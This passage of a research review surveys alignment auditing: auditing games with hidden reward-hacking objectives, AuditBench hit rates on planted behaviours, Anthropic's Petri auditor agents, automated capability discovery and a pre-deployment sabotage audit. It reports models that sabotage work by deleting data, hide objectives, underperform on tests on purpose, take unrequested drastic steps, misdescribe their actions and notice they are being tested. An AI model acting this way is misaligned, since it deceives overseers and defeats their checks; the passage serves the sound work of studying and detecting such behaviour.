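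The study also tested only a narrow kind of exploration. Jonas and Kording recorded an enormous amount of data, but only while the chip was starting up three video games, with nobody playing. They think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Nobody can make a brain do that, but an experimenter can easily give a language model hundreds of prompts that differ in one feature. So the result is evidence against collecting more and more data from a few contexts, but not against varying the contexts systematically.

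### Finding a hidden objective

No language model is understood as well as the 6502, but researchers can train a behaviour into one and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. This is called an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran one with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. The model that Lindsey and colleagues examined had the same kind of hidden objective.

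*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. With so few teams, the share of similar teams that would succeed could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The paper also mentions a game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

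Marks and colleagues also introduced user persona sampling, which later studies have used. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, but here the investigator has it write the user's next message. This may bring out things that the model has learned not to mention as the assistant. Text completion drops the chat format entirely and has the model continue a piece of text.

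People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers at Anthropic built agents to play instead. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to an agent's success on the model with the hidden objective. Outside researchers can seldom search a new model's training data, so this result is a poor guide to what they could find. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

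### Agents that choose what to try

An agent that explores on its own has to propose a situation, run the model in it, read the result and choose what to try next. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, left all of this to a "scientist" model, which investigates a "subject" model in a loop:

1. The scientist looks at a random selection of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It checks how easily the subject solves a draft and adjusts the difficulty.
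2. It compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
3. The subject attempts the task several times. The program scores the answers if there is a single correct one, and otherwise a judge model does.
4. The task goes into an archive, as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and as a failure if it consistently fails. Later proposals start from this larger archive.

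With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about $0.10 each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but sometimes failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search was far from finished.

The results also depended on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist and GPT-4o was still the subject, Claude found 2,873 new tasks, which tended to be more abstract. One was to design a language for a species that lives in the dark and communicates by echoes. A single scientist model will therefore overlook whole areas of a subject's behaviour, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

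To check the results, people reviewed a sample of the tasks and answers. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The judge's verdicts matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. This score combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct answers it recognised. The judge was slightly too lenient, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks.

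Even so, some of the findings look doubtful on a close reading. Lu and colleagues credit GPT-4o with surprisingly good spatial reasoning on a task where it had to identify an object from three views. The object is 7 units tall in the front view but 5 in the side view, so no such object exists. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, but the task describes the front view as a square with a triangle on top, and a square pyramid would look like a plain triangle from the front.

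The survey shows how many of the recorded findings hold up, but not how many behaviours the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of what GPT-4o can do.

With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for testing models for risky behaviour, a researcher supplies the first idea by writing a "seed instruction", which might tell an auditor model to play a hospital patient who believes the doctor is poisoning them. The auditor fills in the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the target model calls. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts and revises the instruction.

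Anthropic had people come up with the ideas because the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, though good at producing variations on one. This is consistent with the results of Lu and colleagues, whose tasks were mostly short puzzles that did not have to resemble real use.

Anthropic's work on whistleblowing shows how such a tool can lead from exploration to a test. In some transcripts, a model working for a fictional company reported the company's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Researchers read these transcripts, picked out four factors that might matter, and varied each one. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they worked autonomously and when the company's leaders were involved. Suspicious remarks, for example that the regulator must not find out, measurably affected only two of the models. Some models reported a company for secretly pouring clean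 water into the ocean, which suggests they were partly responding to the kind of story they seemed to be in.

In a comparison of 14 models, five models took turns as auditor and judge. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic advises using the scores only to compare models, because their absolute values depend on which seed instructions people wrote.

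The auditors were also easy to recognise. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added a program that checks each of the auditor's actions and makes the auditor redo any that seem unrealistic. Researchers also rewrote the seed instructions and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. On Claude models, the program and the rewriting together led to a median drop of 47% in how often the target said it was being tested.

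In the more realistic test, several models took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Researchers who read the transcripts concluded that this was probably because the opportunities for such steps came later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. A more realistic test can therefore reveal less misbehaviour even when the model is no better behaved. Version 3.0, which Meridian Labs now maintains, separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can adapt each to the system they are testing, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

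### Hit rates on planted behaviours

Petri's model comparisons cannot provide a hit rate either, since nobody planted anything in those models. AuditBench can, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of its models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it.

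The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model and write the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if one of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool. The table gives the results for some of the tools.

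| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| text completion, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| user persona sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| choosing the first words of the target's reply, with the helper | 51.6% |
| any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| summaries and transcripts from the first version of Petri | 30.9% |
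| changing the target's internal activity in the direction of honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box methods, and they helped only when another model supplied variety. Without that help, the agent did not use text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. With helper-assisted user persona sampling, the agent found the favouritism towards Anthropic in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target model. The target had invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different companies. With chat alone, the agent rarely found this behaviour.

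Tools that look inside the model were less useful overall but helped in some cases. One version is sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for regulation and criticism of government. With some black-box tools, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

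Tools often turned up good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Another model cheats on programming problems that have no solution. The sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Lindsey and colleagues expected that finding the right hypothesis about a model would often be harder than testing it, and these failures support that view.

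Giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered its average success rate but helped with some behaviours. The agent recognised a model that gives in to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. It recognised a strong concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with them and 60 without. Transcripts, like a hypothesis, can narrow a search too early. Petri's standard seed instructions are mostly about opportunities for serious sabotage, and agents that had read the summaries spent much of their effort on the ideas in them and questioned the target only about a third as often.

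The success rates are a poor measure of false alarms. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, and the agent was never tested on a model without a planted behaviour. The rates are also based on only 14 behaviours, so a different selection might change them a lot.

### People and agents on the same models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. They mixed two harmless versions of a Claude model with three they had trained to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but had not trained to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor, Anthropic's internal version of Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit from some 700 seed instructions. A researcher who regularly takes part in such audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

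He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The result is unlikely to be luck, because tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts, and picking three at random, knowing that there were three saboteurs, would succeed once in ten. But two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit raises a false alarm. An auditor who wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

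The automated auditor's scores and final report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but its summary left them out. The average scores did not reveal these two saboteurs either, because the harmless versions also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the judge had marked as bizarre.

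This is direct evidence that a person adds something, but it does not show how a person would have done without the agent. Nobody could have written and read 2,100 transcripts in two hours. The fault also lay in one step, the summary, so a better way of combining the transcripts might remove much of the person's advantage. The four human teams in the earlier game and the agent in AuditBench worked on different models with different tools, so their success rates do not show whether people or agents do better.

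### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

All these hit rates are too optimistic if planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, and there is good reason to suspect they are. Minder and colleagues, whom Sheshadri and colleagues cite, found that training on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in a model's internal activity. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave no such traces.

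Success also depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The easiest and hardest groups of models in AuditBench had the same 14 behaviours. In the easiest group, the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over all tools. In the hardest group, the models had learned from example conversations, and the agent's average fell to 22.2%. No tool raised its success in that group by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. A success rate therefore depends partly on how the organisers trained the model, and nobody knows which kind of training is closest to the way such behaviours arise naturally.

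Planting can also create clues of its own. When researchers had one of the saboteur models continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their training method caused this, and that the same technique might fail on a more realistic saboteur model.

Other features make planted behaviours harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas a model with a natural habit such as excessive apology would not have been. In the sabotage audit, the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The investigator may also find a real peculiarity of the original Llama model, which counts as a wrong guess because nobody planted it.

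Automated exploration has also found behaviours that nobody planted. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found that two copies of Claude Opus 4 tend to drift towards spiritual themes. Using Petri, Anthropic found that Grok 4 sometimes did something nobody had asked for and then misdescribed it when questioned. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic explored OpenAI's public models in thousands of simulated interactions, some of which they read by hand. These discoveries show that the methods work outside artificial cases, but they don't provide a hit rate, because nobody knows how many natural behaviours the same searches missed.

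Researchers could test an exploratory agent on an older model whose habits users have since described in detail, and count how many of these habits the agent finds without having read about them. One result by Lu and colleagues comes close to this. GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, investigated a small Llama 3 model released the following year and found that it could get stuck repeating the same reasoning about a puzzle endlessly. People already knew of this failure in other small models, so it is a fairly easy case.

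Scoring investigators against a list of known behaviours might reward the wrong thing, even if the list is perfect. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argues for measuring progress in auditing by such scores. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that great science creates new concepts, which can't be scored against the old ones. In AuditBench, a guess counts only if it matches the organisers' description. Someone checking Ampère's results against a list of rules about "above" and "below" would have found no entry for "left of the current". Organisers could partly address this objection by asking investigators to forecast the model's answers to new prompts. Investigators would then get credit for an unfamiliar concept if it improved their forecasts.
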